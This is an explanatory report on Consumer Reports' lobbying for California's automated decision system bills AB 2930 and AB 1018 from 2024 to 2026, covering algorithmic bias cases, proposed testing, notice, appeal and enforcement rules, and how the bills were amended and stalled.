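# Consumer Reports and California's automated decision bills, 2024 to 2026

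## Consumer Reports and the rules it wants for automated decisions

Consumer Reports (CR) is an independent, nonprofit consumer organisation in the United States. Founded in 1936, it became known for testing products, and it also surveys consumers, publishes journalism and lobbies for consumer protection laws. In recent years it has pressed California to regulate the software that companies and public agencies use when deciding who gets a job, an apartment, a loan or medical care. It backed two such bills by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, AB 2930 in 2024 and AB 1018 in 2025 and 2026, but neither became law. Its August 2025 position paper, *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems*, is the most compact statement of what it wants.

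The contact on that paper is Grace Gedye, CR's policy analyst for artificial intelligence. She previously covered California's economic and technology policy for the news organisation CalMatters, according to Consumer Reports' staff profile *Grace Gedye*. Justin Brookman directs CR's technology policy. In Sacramento, CR also works through an outside lobbyist, Becca Cramer-Mowder of Kaiser Advocacy. CR reported having 175,000 members in California in its *CR SB 259 support letter* (2025).

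### What the software does

An automated decision system (ADS) is software that produces a score, classification or recommendation used to assist or replace human judgement about people. Examples include programs that rank résumés or rate prospective tenants. The bills cover an ADS only when it plays a part in a consequential decision. *AB 1018* (2025), a staff analysis of the second bill by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, defines this as a decision that materially affects the cost, terms, quality or accessibility of things such as work, housing, insurance and health care. The developer designs or substantially modifies the system, the deployer uses it to make or help make the decision, and the subject is the person the decision affects. A bank that builds its own lending model is both developer and deployer.

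Developers typically build such systems with machine learning. They give a program records of past cases with known outcomes, and the program adjusts its internal weights until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. It then scores new people. The results depend heavily on which outcome the developer chose for the program to predict, and the best-documented case in CR's paper concerns that choice.

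Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to identify patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted health care costs, not illness. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them, and a very sick patient could have a low predicted cost. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

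The researchers reported this to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the researchers and the manufacturer then built a version that combined predicted cost with predicted chronic illness, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. Lawyers call the original result disparate impact, which means a different effect on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. It differs from disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex.

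CR's other examples carry less weight. One résumé screener identified high school lacrosse and the name Jared as the best predictors of job performance, and a hiring test gave high marks for English to someone who answered only in German. These examples show that absurd systems reach the market, but not how many do. The committee's analysts credit ADSs with efficiency, uniformity and an ability to find patterns in very large datasets. CR itself accepts that AI tools can benefit consumers, but wants rules on their use.

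### Why existing law is hard to use

Much of the discrimination at issue is already illegal. *CR Publishes Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations*, Consumer Reports' longer list of proposals from March 2024, cites civil rights laws and federal laws on credit and unfair business practices. California has its own civil rights laws, including the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which guarantees equal treatment in business establishments, and the Fair Employment and Housing Act.

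Somebody has to suspect a violation before they can use any of these laws. A rejected applicant may not learn from the letter that software scored the application, who sold the software or what data went into it. Disparate impact is even harder to spot, because it appears only when someone compares results across many people, and a single applicant has one result. Consumer Reports says in its paper that secrecy makes consumer protection, civil rights and labour laws difficult to enforce.

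Gedye developed the argument in an October 2025 briefing with Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. *Safeguards to Ensure that Artificial Intelligence is a Net Benefit to Consumers* describes a complaint that the American Civil Liberties Union brought against the software company Intuit and HireVue, a vendor of automated video interviews. The complaint alleges that an applicant, D.K., asked for an accommodation and did not get one, and that Intuit rejected her with advice to "practice active listening". D.K. knew that an automated tool was involved, whereas a résumé screener gives applicants no such sign. In another case, *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff cited the timing of a rejection that came 55 minutes after an application submitted at 12:55 a.m. Workday says that its tools make no hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control.

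Gedye and Scherer think companies have good reason not to disclose that they use automated decisions, since such decisions are unpopular and disclosure invites scrutiny from regulators. Consumer Reports surveyed 2,022 US adults in May 2024 and found a majority uncomfortable with such technology in housing, employment and health care, which supports the claim that it is unpopular. How often companies conceal its use is unknown.

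### The demands of August 2025

CR addresses its position paper to state and federal lawmakers generally and presents Colorado's SB 205 as a baseline. As the governor signed it in 2024, that bill combined notice, explanation, correction and appeal.

CR wants companies to test their products for bias, accuracy and compliance with existing law before sale, and periodically afterwards. The aim is to find faults before they affect thousands of people who cannot see them. CR's example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. CR describes it as only "slightly more accurate than simply flipping a coin". Researchers measure such tools by the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated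 Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three outside studies and found a score of 0.65, which is better than a coin toss but well below the 0.76 to 0.83 the vendor had reported.

The second version of the model illustrates why CR asks for repeated tests. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined 227,091 hospital stays and found scores between 0.82 and 0.92, with large differences between institutions and many false alarms. It recommended that each hospital check the model locally. A developer's test before sale could not have shown how the model would perform in a particular hospital.

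Consumer Reports' 2025 paper sets no error rate or disparity at which a product must stay off the market. It also doesn't specify who should do the testing. In March 2024 Consumer Reports had called for independent, third-party testing under common standards, but in the 2025 paper it asks only that companies test. A test can also repeat the developer's mistake. The hospital algorithm might well have passed a test that compared its predictions with actual spending.

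**Information before and after.** CR asks for "actionable information" about how the system influences a decision, both before and after the decision is made. Notice beforehand would let a person like D.K. ask for an accommodation in time, and an explanation afterwards would let a rejected borrower check the basis for the decision. The 2024 recommendations specify that the explanation should be clear enough for a consumer to tell whether the decision rested on inaccurate information, and should include steps that could improve the outcome. They also say that companies should not use a tool for consequential decisions if it is too complex to explain in this way.

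A strict reading of that last rule would exclude some of the more accurate systems. The committee's analysts quote the writer Brian Christian's observation that the most powerful models are on the whole the least intelligible. The 2025 paper does not repeat the ban. It also includes no right to opt out, so a job applicant who dislikes the notice must either accept the software or look elsewhere. CR asks for testing as well, because even a very good explanation covers only one person's case and will not reveal that the system rejects one group twice as often as another.

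Third, the paper demands that consumers be able to correct and appeal consequential decisions. This could help with the background check errors CR describes, which have cost people jobs and income and led them to sue. If an applicant is rejected because a report attributes a stranger's conviction to them, correcting the report removes the reason for the rejection.

Correcting the data does little when the data are right and the model is wrong. In the hospital case, the spending figures could be accurate and the score still misleading. An appeal could catch that kind of fault if the reviewer really examines the decision. Gedye and Scherer cite press reports that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They therefore ask explicitly for "human review", a phrase missing from CR's own paper. An appeal may also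 come too late, since the employer may have filled the job by the time an applicant wins.

**Enforcement.** In its 2025 paper, CR asks for either a private right of action, which would let individuals sue over violations, or "well-funded enforcement" by state offices. In 2024 it had asked for both private lawsuits and more money for regulators, arguing that public agencies had nowhere near the capacity to enforce algorithmic bias laws on their own. The 2025 position leaves room for bills without a private right of action if public enforcement is well funded, though a legislature can create a duty one year and decline to fund its enforcement the next.

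Gedye and Scherer cite research showing that companies "almost totally ignored" New York City's ordinance on hiring software, which took effect in 2023. They blame weak penalties and a narrow definition. The ordinance covers only systems that effectively replace or dominate human decision-making, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders can't easily tell the two causes apart, because an employer who thinks the law does not apply and one who ignores it both publish nothing. Either way, stronger enforcement would not have been enough without a wider definition. Lawsuits are also limited, because they mostly come after the loss and a person needs notice before there is anything to sue about.

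### How a California bill becomes law

California's legislature has two chambers, the 80-member Assembly and the 40-member Senate. Bills that start in the Assembly are labeled AB, and those that start in the Senate are labeled SB. A bill goes first to one or more policy committees and then, if it would cost the state money, to an appropriations committee, which can stop it by holding it. If it survives, it goes to a floor vote, where it needs a majority of all the chamber's members, not just those present. The second chamber repeats the process. If it changes the text, the first chamber must vote again to accept the changes, a step called concurrence.

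The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a 2025 bill on employers' use of automated decision systems, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools. The committee received 90 bills that year, and 35 became law.

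California's legislative sessions last two years. A bill that stalls in the first year can resume in the second and is known as a two-year bill. One that stalls in the second year dies with the session, and its author has to start again. A bill awaiting a floor vote may also be moved to the inactive file, a list of bills that the author or floor manager does not want voted on, often because they lack the votes or are still being negotiated. It can be brought back during the same session. The most recent session covered 2025 and 2026, and the governor's last day to sign or veto its bills was 30 September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

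### Other California bills

Besides AB 2930, AB 1018 and SB 892 (a 2024 bill on the state's own purchases of AI), CR took positions on several California bills about AI-generated content and algorithmic pricing. Of these, only AB 853 (2025), which CR supported and Newsom signed, became law. It requires large online platforms to show users where content came from and makers of recording devices to offer a way of marking authentic material. CR also co-sponsored AB 446 (2025), meaning that it helped to promote the bill from outside the legislature. The bill aimed to stop companies from setting individual prices with personal data gathered by electronic surveillance. Assemblymember Christopher Ward, who wrote the bill, held it back after the Senate appropriations committee weakened it, according to Consumer Reports' *California’s Surveillance Pricing Protection Act (AB 446) fails to advance California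 legislature*, and it went to the inactive file. CR supported SB 259, a bill against prices that vary with a shopper's device, which ended 2025 on the Assembly's inactive file. In 2026 CR and the advocacy group TechEquity co-sponsored Ward's next attempt, AB 2564, which covered tangible goods. It passed the Assembly 42 to 21 in May and the Senate 22 to 14 on 31 August, the last day of the session, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026). The Assembly still had to concur in the Senate's changes, but it did not vote before the midnight deadline.

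## AB 2930 in 2024: from conditional support to support

Bauer-Kahan first tried to regulate algorithmic bias in 2023, with AB 331. Two Assembly policy committees passed the bill, but the appropriations committee held it amid what *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again* (He, 2024) describes as broad industry opposition.

AB 2930, which she introduced in February 2024, kept most of AB 331's duties. Developers and deployers would have to carry out an annual impact assessment, a documented check of an ADS for discrimination and other risks, and deployers would have to notify the people they used it on. But enforcement was much weaker. AB 331 had given individuals a private right of action against deployers and required companies to file each assessment with the California Civil Rights Department within 60 days of completion. Under AB 2930 as introduced, only public prosecutors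 could bring civil suits, and companies had to produce an assessment only if the department asked for it. The bill also dropped the department's power to share assessments with other state bodies. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *AB 2930* (2024), written for a hearing on 16 April, that this left it unclear how prosecutors would support a discrimination claim.

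### The letter of 3 April

Consumer Reports took a "support if amended" position, meaning it would back the bill only if its author, Bauer-Kahan, changed it. On 3 April 2024, it and 14 other organisations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, the union SEIU California and the California Nurses Association, sent her a marked-up text with reasons for each change (Consumer Reports, 2024).

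The signatories' main complaint was about the definition of an ADS. The bill covered a system only if someone had specifically developed and marketed it, or specifically modified it, to make a consequential decision or be a "controlling factor" in one. The signatories saw two easy ways to avoid coverage. A developer could state in its marketing material that the product was not designed to be a controlling factor in any decision, and a deployer could have an employee rubber-stamp the output. For example, a letting agent who sees fifty software ratings a day might turn down everyone the software marks as high risk, yet on paper the agent would control every decision. The signatories added that civil rights law already applies to any decision that a forbidden factor influenced, so a "controlling factor" test would make the bill narrower than the law it was supposed to help enforce. They proposed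 changing the term to "contributing factor".

Later that month Bauer-Kahan chose "substantial factor" instead. According to the committee's staff, she did not want the bill to cover an algorithm whose role was too minor to change the outcome.

The signatories also wanted stronger impact assessments. The original text required employers to check only for disparate impact, which would miss disparate treatment, the use of proxies (traits that correlate with a protected characteristic, as a postcode can with race) and barriers that shut out disabled applicants. The text also let companies assess themselves. The letter asked for an auditor with no financial or personal ties to the company, full access to the relevant information and a duty to keep records. Under the original text, an employer could also start using a system on 3 January 2025 and not finish assessing it until 2 January 2026.

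One of the less prominent requests, which may have been among the most useful, was to require deployers to check whether the attributes a system uses are relevant to the decision. For the hospital algorithm that predicted spending, deployers would have had to ask whether past spending is a good measure of how sick someone is.

The bill required that people be given a plain-language description of the system before a decision, but no notice afterwards. The signatories wanted a specific, accurate and actionable explanation of the output, partly so that people could tell whether the system might have violated their rights. They also objected that people could opt out only of decisions made "solely" by software, because having a person approve the output without reviewing it would defeat that right too.

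The first enforcement request was for the private right of action, again because public agencies lacked the capacity to act alone. The signatories also wanted to remove the right to cure, which gave a company 45 days to fix a violation after a warning. They blamed a similar right in California's consumer privacy law for the state bringing only one enforcement action in that law's first four years. That figure fits their account, but it could also reflect other causes, such as a shortage of staff. The signatories also expected developers to label their systems proprietary under the bill's trade secret provisions and withhold information that deployers needed for their own assessments and notices.

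The letter asked Bauer-Kahan to limit the employment provisions to recruitment and hiring, excluding existing workers. The signatories, who included unions, argued that software used to manage workers causes many harms besides the discrimination the bill targeted, that many different laws apply to it, and that an employee is in a weaker position than an ordinary consumer. They wanted separate rules for it, developed with unions and other experts on workers' rights. For hiring, they asked for wider coverage, including targeted job advertisements and software that picks out people on LinkedIn who have not applied. When Consumer Reports summarised the letter on its own website, it listed the other main requests but did not mention the proposal to exclude existing workers.

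### The evidence from New York City

To show what happens under a narrow definition, the signatories cited *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's hiring law by researchers at Cornell University, CR and the research institute Data & Society. Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and gender bias every year, to publish the audit report and to post a notice with the job listing. The study's 155 student investigators looked for these documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5 per cent) and notices from 13 (about 3 per cent).

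The signatories took this to mean that few companies were conducting the audits or making the disclosures the law required. The study does not fully support that conclusion, because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, and some may not use such software at all. The researchers warn that a missing report does not establish non-compliance, so the 5 per cent is not a compliance rate.

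It is better evidence of what applicants can find out. Consumer Reports concluded in *New Research* that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the notices and audits. The city's enforcement was also poor. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

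### The June amendments

Bauer-Kahan met some of the requests in April. Besides changing the "controlling factor" test, she let the Civil Rights Department sue and share assessments with prosecutors, and she added a clause preserving people's rights under other laws. The Assembly passed the bill 50 to 14 on 21 May. The larger concessions came in the Senate in June.

Consumer Reports did not date its announcement of full support, but it named five changes from "recent weeks", and all five are in the text of 24 June, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930* (2024), an analysis for the hearing on 2 July, already lists CR as a supporter. The switch therefore probably came in the last week of June. The five changes were:

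- The definition no longer required that anyone had specifically developed or modified the system for consequential decisions. An employer who ranked applicants with a general-purpose product would now need to comply.
- A "substantial factor" became any element of the process "capable of altering the outcome". This covers the letting agent's software, since a different rating would have led to a different answer.
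- The notice before a decision had to state which personal characteristics the system measures, how it measures them and how they contribute to the decision, and to summarise the latest impact assessment.
- After the decision, the deployer had to explain the principal factors behind it and let the person correct wrong personal data.
- If an assessment identified a reasonable risk of algorithmic discrimination, the company could not use or supply the system until it had mitigated the risk.

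The last change replaced a flat ban on systems that result in discrimination with a ban that applied before anyone was harmed. That was an advantage, but the new ban depended on the company finding the risk in its own assessment. A company whose careless assessment missed the risk could go ahead under this provision, though it could still face claims under existing civil rights law. Many deployers could rely on the developer's assessment instead of doing their own, provided they used the system as intended, made no substantial modifications and had received the developer's documentation.

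This made the missing independent auditor more important. Several of the coalition's other requests were missing from the June text too:

| Request in the April letter | Text of 24 June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Independent auditors | Companies may assess their own systems |
| Private right of action | Only public attorneys and the Civil Rights Department may sue |
| Automatic filing of assessments | Companies must supply an assessment within 30 days if the privacy agency requests it |
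| No right to cure | The 45-day cure period stays |
| No special trade secret protection | The protection stays, and assessments given to the state are exempt from public records requests |
| A wider right to opt out | The right still covers only decisions based solely on an ADS, and only where an alternative is technically feasible |
| No rules on existing workers | The bill still covers pay, promotion, termination and task allocation |
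| Consultation with stakeholders | No such duty |

Fixing a violation within the 45-day cure period blocked only a claim for an injunction, so a company could still face a civil penalty of $25,000 in a discrimination case. That penalty did not apply to other violations. A deployer that had never sent notices could wait for a warning, start sending them before the period ended and probably lose little by the delay.

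CR said it wanted the bill strengthened further. Its support was still defensible, because the amendments dealt with the definition that determined whether any of the other duties applied. They also gave people an explanation they would not otherwise receive. Of the 15 organisations that signed the April letter, 12 were on the Senate committee's list of supporters. The California Nurses Association still wanted the rules on existing workers removed and kept its conditional position. Microsoft and Workday, the company in the *Mobley* case, had supported the bill in April but were not on the July list.

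### Objections and replies

Google objected to the phrase "unjustified differential treatment" in the definition of algorithmic discrimination. It argued that the phrase would create a new kind of illegal discrimination that applied to software but not to people, and asked for "unlawful" instead. Bauer-Kahan made that change in June but kept the words "contributes to", which Google wanted to replace with "results in". The amended definition was based on discrimination that was already illegal, and the bill mainly added duties to look for it and tell people about the system. Google had also said that even a corrected definition would cause confusion by adding a second enforcement mechanism, and the amendment did not address that objection.

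The Consumer Technology Association complained that companies would have to assess "any" ADS, however small the risk. The complaint had some merit. Although the bill applied only to systems capable of altering a consequential decision, the June list of such decisions was very long, ranging from medical care and criminal sentencing to short-term lodging and the detection of student plagiarism.

Banks, insurers and health care groups each wanted an exemption, arguing that other laws already regulated them. The Senate committee's staff replied that the bill added to existing legal requirements without changing them. That addresses a worry about conflict with existing anti-discrimination law but not the complaint about duplication, since a bank would have to satisfy both its existing regulators and the new law.

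Some of the opposition came from outside business. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought one set of standards could not suit so many different kinds of decision. ACLU California Action also opposed the bill.

The California Privacy Protection Agency was drafting its own rules on automated decisions, which covered risk assessments, notices and opt-outs for businesses above a certain size. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024) warned the agency's board that many companies would face two overlapping sets of requirements, which could diverge further whenever the legislature amended the law. AB 2930 let the agency request assessments and fine companies that withheld them, but gave it no power to enforce the main duties or write rules about them. Mahoney recommended supporting the bill if it gave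 the agency both powers and accepted equivalent assessments done under other laws. She also wanted people to be able to opt out of decisions in which an ADS played a substantial role, much as CR's coalition did. Bauer-Kahan told the agency's staff that she needed more time to consider the suggestions.

### August 2024

On 15 August the Senate Appropriations Committee cut most of the bill and then passed it 4 to 2. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Pared to Employment Acts* (2024) reported that the cuts were meant to reduce costs. The committee had described the potential cost to the Civil Rights Department as unknown but possibly significant, because nobody knew how many systems the bill would regulate or how many complaints would follow.

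The amendments limited the bill to employment, namely hiring, termination, pay, promotion and automated task allocation. They removed housing, lending, insurance, health care, education, utilities, criminal justice, legal services and voting. They also removed government bodies' duties as developers and deployers. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, notes that the attorney general lost the power to sue and the privacy agency lost the power to request assessments. The Civil Rights Department became the only enforcer. In April, business groups had asked for a single enforcer, but they had wanted it to be the attorney general.

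Further amendments on 28 August replaced "automated decision tool" with "automated decision system" and excluded tools such as spam filters and calculators. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2930 (Automated decision systems)* (2024), let the Civil Rights Department demand an assessment within 30 days and kept the cure period and the trade secret protection. The definition of a consequential decision still mentioned government benefits and penalties, probably a leftover, since the definition of a deployer no longer included public agencies.

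The result was awkward for CR, a consumer organisation that had campaigned on housing, credit and health care and was now on record as backing a bill about employment alone. The final version still covered the management of existing workers, despite the request in the April letter to leave that out, but it at least preserved employees' rights under other laws, employment contracts and collective bargaining agreements. The *Senate Third Reading Packet* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2024) still listed CR as a supporter, but the argument printed there came from the coalition's earlier letter, so the packet is weak evidence of what CR thought of the narrower bill. Insurers, banks and hospitals also stayed on the list of opponents, perhaps because they are employers too.

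The Senate never voted on AB 2930, and the bill died at the end of the session. On Saturday 31 August, the last day, Senator Thomas Umberg had it moved to the inactive file. He had voted for it in July as chair of the Judiciary Committee, and the official history gives no reason for his request. The move came about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024). Even if the Senate had passed the bill then, the Assembly would still have had to concur.

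CR also supported SB 892 that year, a bill by Senator Steve Padilla on the state's own purchases of ADSs. It would have required the California Department of Technology to adopt a risk management standard, including a procedure for assessing systems before the state bought them. Purchase contracts would have had to include a completed risk assessment, risk controls, a procedure for monitoring harmful incidents and a duty to notify the people likely to be affected. CR liked that the bill recognised the risks of AI to safety, privacy and civil rights while leaving room for innovation in public services. The bill was much less divisive than AB 2930, and the Senate first passed it 37 to 0, as recorded in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 892* (2024). The legislature sent the final version to Newsom in September, but he vetoed it.

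In December, Bauer-Kahan told Bloomberg that she would introduce a third version in 2025 that would again cover all business sectors rather than only employment, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals.

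## AB 1018 in 2025: testing, notice, explanation and appeal

Bauer-Kahan introduced another bill, AB 1018, in early 2025. It again covered far more than employment, listing 16 categories of consequential decisions, including housing, lending, health care, insurance, elections and internet access. SEIU California and TechEquity Action sponsored the bill.

Consumer Reports supported AB 1018 from the first committee stage, this time without conditions. On 15 April 2025 Grace Gedye signed a joint letter for CR, alongside nearly 50 unions, civil rights groups and other consumer organisations. A co-signer, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), published it as *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The letter made four arguments for the bill. Companies would have to test their systems for discrimination before using them on the public, and an independent third party would verify the tests.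 People would learn beforehand that a tool would help make a critical decision about them. Afterwards they would get an explanation of what the tool did, which personal information it used and what role it played. They would also gain some control through rights to opt out, correct wrong information and appeal. The letter did not discuss enforcement, although a year earlier CR and its allies had asked for individuals to have the right to sue.

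The letter offered little evidence. Besides the hospital algorithm that predicted spending, it cited a 2021 investigation by the news site The Markup, saying that lending models were "twice as likely" to deny Black applicants as White applicants with the same financial profile. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee, citing the same investigation, put the difference at 80 per cent.

CR's documented role in the campaign was written support. Legislative staff listed it as a supporter in April, July and September. Such lists record positions but not who spoke, so they don't show whether CR also testified on AB 1018 or AB 2930.

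### What changed from AB 2930

*AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for the hearing on 22 April, compares the bill with its predecessor. Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee, so its staff were answering critics of their own chair.

AB 2930 covered an ADS that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, meaning it could alter the outcome. AB 1018 covered any ADS designed or used to "make or facilitate" a decision. The staff called this wording more straightforward, and it avoids arguments about what would have happened without the software. It may also cover more systems, since a program can make a decision easier without being able to change it. The bill did not define "facilitate".

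AB 1018 also changed what developers had to test for. AB 2930 required them to test for "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful discrimination, so their reports would have amounted to legal opinions. AB 1018 instead required them to record facts, namely whether they intended the system to treat protected groups differently and whether it was likely to affect those groups differently. If so, they also had to record when this would happen, whether it was necessary and whether they had considered alternatives. It is easier for a company to report that its product rejects women twice as often as men than to admit that it broke the law.

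But AB 1018 did not forbid the use of such a product, whereas the June 2024 text of AB 2930 had required companies to mitigate the risk before using it. The staff relied on existing law to penalize companies, since one that knew of a substantial and unjustified disparity and continued anyway would be creating evidence for a future lawsuit.

AB 1018 also added the independent audits that CR's coalition had failed to get in 2024. A developer's auditor would check whether the developer had tested the system properly. A large deployer's auditor would compare the system's accuracy in use with what the developer had promised and look for disparities the developer had not predicted. The Epic sepsis model shows why checking real results is useful.

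### A rental application under the text of 3 July

Suppose a landlord screens an apartment applicant with a program that turns her eviction, debt and criminal records into a single score. The committee's staff thought the bill would generally cover such scores. It would not cover a service that only compiled the records, and using an ordinary consumer credit score would not by itself create any duties. Under the 3 July text, the landlord's duties would have begun on 1 January 2027.

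The screening company must evaluate the program before offering it to landlords, then every year and after any substantial change. For a program already on the market before 2026, the first evaluation is due by the end of 2026. The company documents how accurate it expects the score to be in tenant screening and whether the score is likely to disadvantage groups such as Black or disabled applicants. An independent auditor checks the evaluation. The landlord receives the results and instructions for using the program, though the company may black out trade secrets.

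Before deciding, the landlord would have to send the applicant a plain-language notice that names the program and its developer, lists the personal characteristics it measures and the sources of the information, and states whether a person will review the score. She could then opt out. The text allowed refusals only in medical emergencies and for certain financial services, so this landlord would have to agree. It did not specify how the landlord should assess her instead.

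If she accepts the score and the landlord turns her down, the landlord has five days to explain which characteristics and sources went into the decision, which factors had a disproportionate effect, what the program produced and whether any human judgement was involved. If the explanation mentions someone else's eviction, she has 30 business days to ask for a correction. She can also appeal in that time, for instance if the eviction was hers but a court later reversed it. The landlord then has 30 business days to deal with each documented request, and another 30 days to correct a wrong decision.

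If everyone used all the time allowed, about four months would pass between the rejection and the remedy. An applicant who objected on the day she got the explanation could still wait more than ten weeks, and these provisions did not require the landlord to hold the apartment for her. They required the landlord to review the appeal but did not require a person to do it.

A deployer, such as a landlord, would need an independent audit of its results, called an impact assessment, only if its use of the system directly affected more than 6,000 people in three years. The first audit would be due before 2030, with another every three years after that. A landlord who screens 2,500 applicants a year would cross the threshold with 7,500 over three years, while one who screens 1,500 a year would reach only 4,500. The threshold spared smaller businesses the expense, but it applied to each deployer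 separately. If a thousand of these smaller landlords used the same program, it would score 1.5 million people a year and none of the landlords would need an audit, although the developer's own tests would still need one.

Each violation carried a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and AB 1018 did not include AB 2930's 45-day cure period. The attorney general, district attorneys, city and county attorneys and the Civil Rights Department could sue, as could the Labor Commissioner over employment decisions. The applicant could not sue under the bill, but she could still bring a claim under existing civil rights law, where the landlord's compliance with AB 1018 would be relevant but not conclusive.

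The bill left unclear what counted as one violation. If each missing notice counted separately, a landlord who sent none to 2,500 applicants would risk up to $62.5 million in a year. The committee's staff agreed that this might need clarifying.

### The case against the bill

The California Chamber of Commerce led a large coalition of industry groups against AB 1018. The coalition argued that civil rights law already bans discrimination regardless of the technology, that human decisions may be just as biased and harder to examine, and that heavy duties would push businesses back to them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill left discrimination law unchanged and added requirements for testing and record-keeping. By July, the bill included a clause confirming that its definitions did not change civil rights claims. The Chamber has a point that software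 can leave a clearer record than a manager's hunch, but a rejected applicant benefits only if someone keeps the records and discloses them, as the bill required.

The complaint about scope was stronger. The Chamber's coalition said the bill covered low-risk tools, and it wanted an exemption for businesses with 100 or fewer employees. The staff answered that a handful of people can build a widely used system, which is a good reason not to base an exemption on the number of employees. They largely conceded the point about low-risk tools, writing that the bill's terms "arguably encompass" technologies that pose little threat of discrimination or play a minor part in a decision.

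The coalition also called the notices, opt-outs and appeals unworkable, and unnecessary in a bill about testing. The staff saw no reason to delete them all but had real doubts about appeals, because an employer often cannot give back a job that someone else has taken. They noted that an employer could still refuse an appeal if it explained why. In an eventual compromise, Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove the opt-out but keep the appeal, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), written for a hearing on 15 July.

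The Chamber predicted that mandatory audits would let the few existing auditors charge inflated fees, with no standards to hold them to. The Assembly staff replied that guidelines on AI generally call for independent evaluation and that the 6,000-person threshold limited the cost. The Chamber was partly right about standards. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a federal report in favour of audits, but the same report says that much work remains on standards. The bill also had the audited company hire the auditor, and it did not define independence. Bauer-Kahan postponed the developers' audits until 2030 so that an auditing market could develop, and dropped the deployers' audits.

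Credit unions and other financial groups objected to the bill, pointing out that federal credit laws already require a lender to give reasons for a denial and a way to dispute the data. They said an appeal would also need a kind of manual underwriting that mortgage lenders have not regularly used for nearly three decades. The bill already excused a deployer from repeating a notice that another law required, but this did not address the objection about appeals.

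Bauer-Kahan responded by exempting financial institutions from the developer's duties for systems they use in financial services. A bank that built its own lending model would not have to test it under AB 1018, even though lending models were the first example of harm in the letter CR signed. The bank would still have to give its customers the notices and a chance to appeal.

### Courts and public agencies

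The bill also applied to government, so public bodies objected too. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated possible costs of hundreds of millions of dollars a year for local agencies, with similar amounts for state agencies and for the courts. The University of California's health system expected to spend $42 million initially and then about $24 million a year. The State Water Board feared that the definition of an ADS would cover its Excel workbooks.

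The projected cost of enforcement was lower. The Civil Rights Department expected to need about $2.2 million in the first year, and the Department of Justice no more than $2.5 million. But the Department of Justice could not do the work within its existing budget. Because the bill did not allow private lawsuits, its enforcement depended on funding for public agencies.

The larger estimates need some caution. The Senate Committee on Appropriations analysed the 17 July text, but the figure for state agencies still included the cost of opt-outs, which that text had removed. The corrections department expected no immediate costs because it did not think it used any ADS. But it listed several risk assessment tools it uses, including COMPAS, which the Assembly committee's staff had treated as a leading example of a biased ADS. If state agencies could not agree on what the bill covered, their cost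 estimates were unlikely to be precise.

The Judicial Council, the policymaking body of California's courts, had a more serious worry about the pretrial risk tools that judges use to help decide whether to release a defendant. Universities, nonprofits and the state of Virginia develop some of these tools and have little financial reason to meet California's requirements, so the courts might lose all of them. Under the bill, if a developer supplied no documents, a deployer that affected more than 6,000 people in three years would take on the developer's duties. A court might then have been able to test a tool itself, but at its own expense.

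The courts say pretrial tools reduce bias. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that COMPAS, as used in one Florida county, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants. A particular tool may reduce bias or produce it, and testing is the way to find out. That supports the bill's aim, but it leaves open what a court would use if the developer withdrew its tool.

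### The amendments of 17 July and 5 September

Bauer-Kahan removed the right to opt out, as the text of 17 July shows. Businesses covered by California's privacy law would still have to follow any opt-out rules that the state's privacy agency adopted. Developers would now have to repeat their evaluation only once a year, even if they changed the system in between, and deployers could give the notice before a decision by automatic reply. City attorneys and county counsel could sue only where a city had more than 750,000 people. The rental applicant would still learn about the score but could no longer refuse it under the bill, and no auditor would have to examine whom the landlord had rejected.

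In its position paper the following month, CR did not ask for independent audits or an opt-out, so its demands were close to what remained in AB 1018, though this may be a coincidence.

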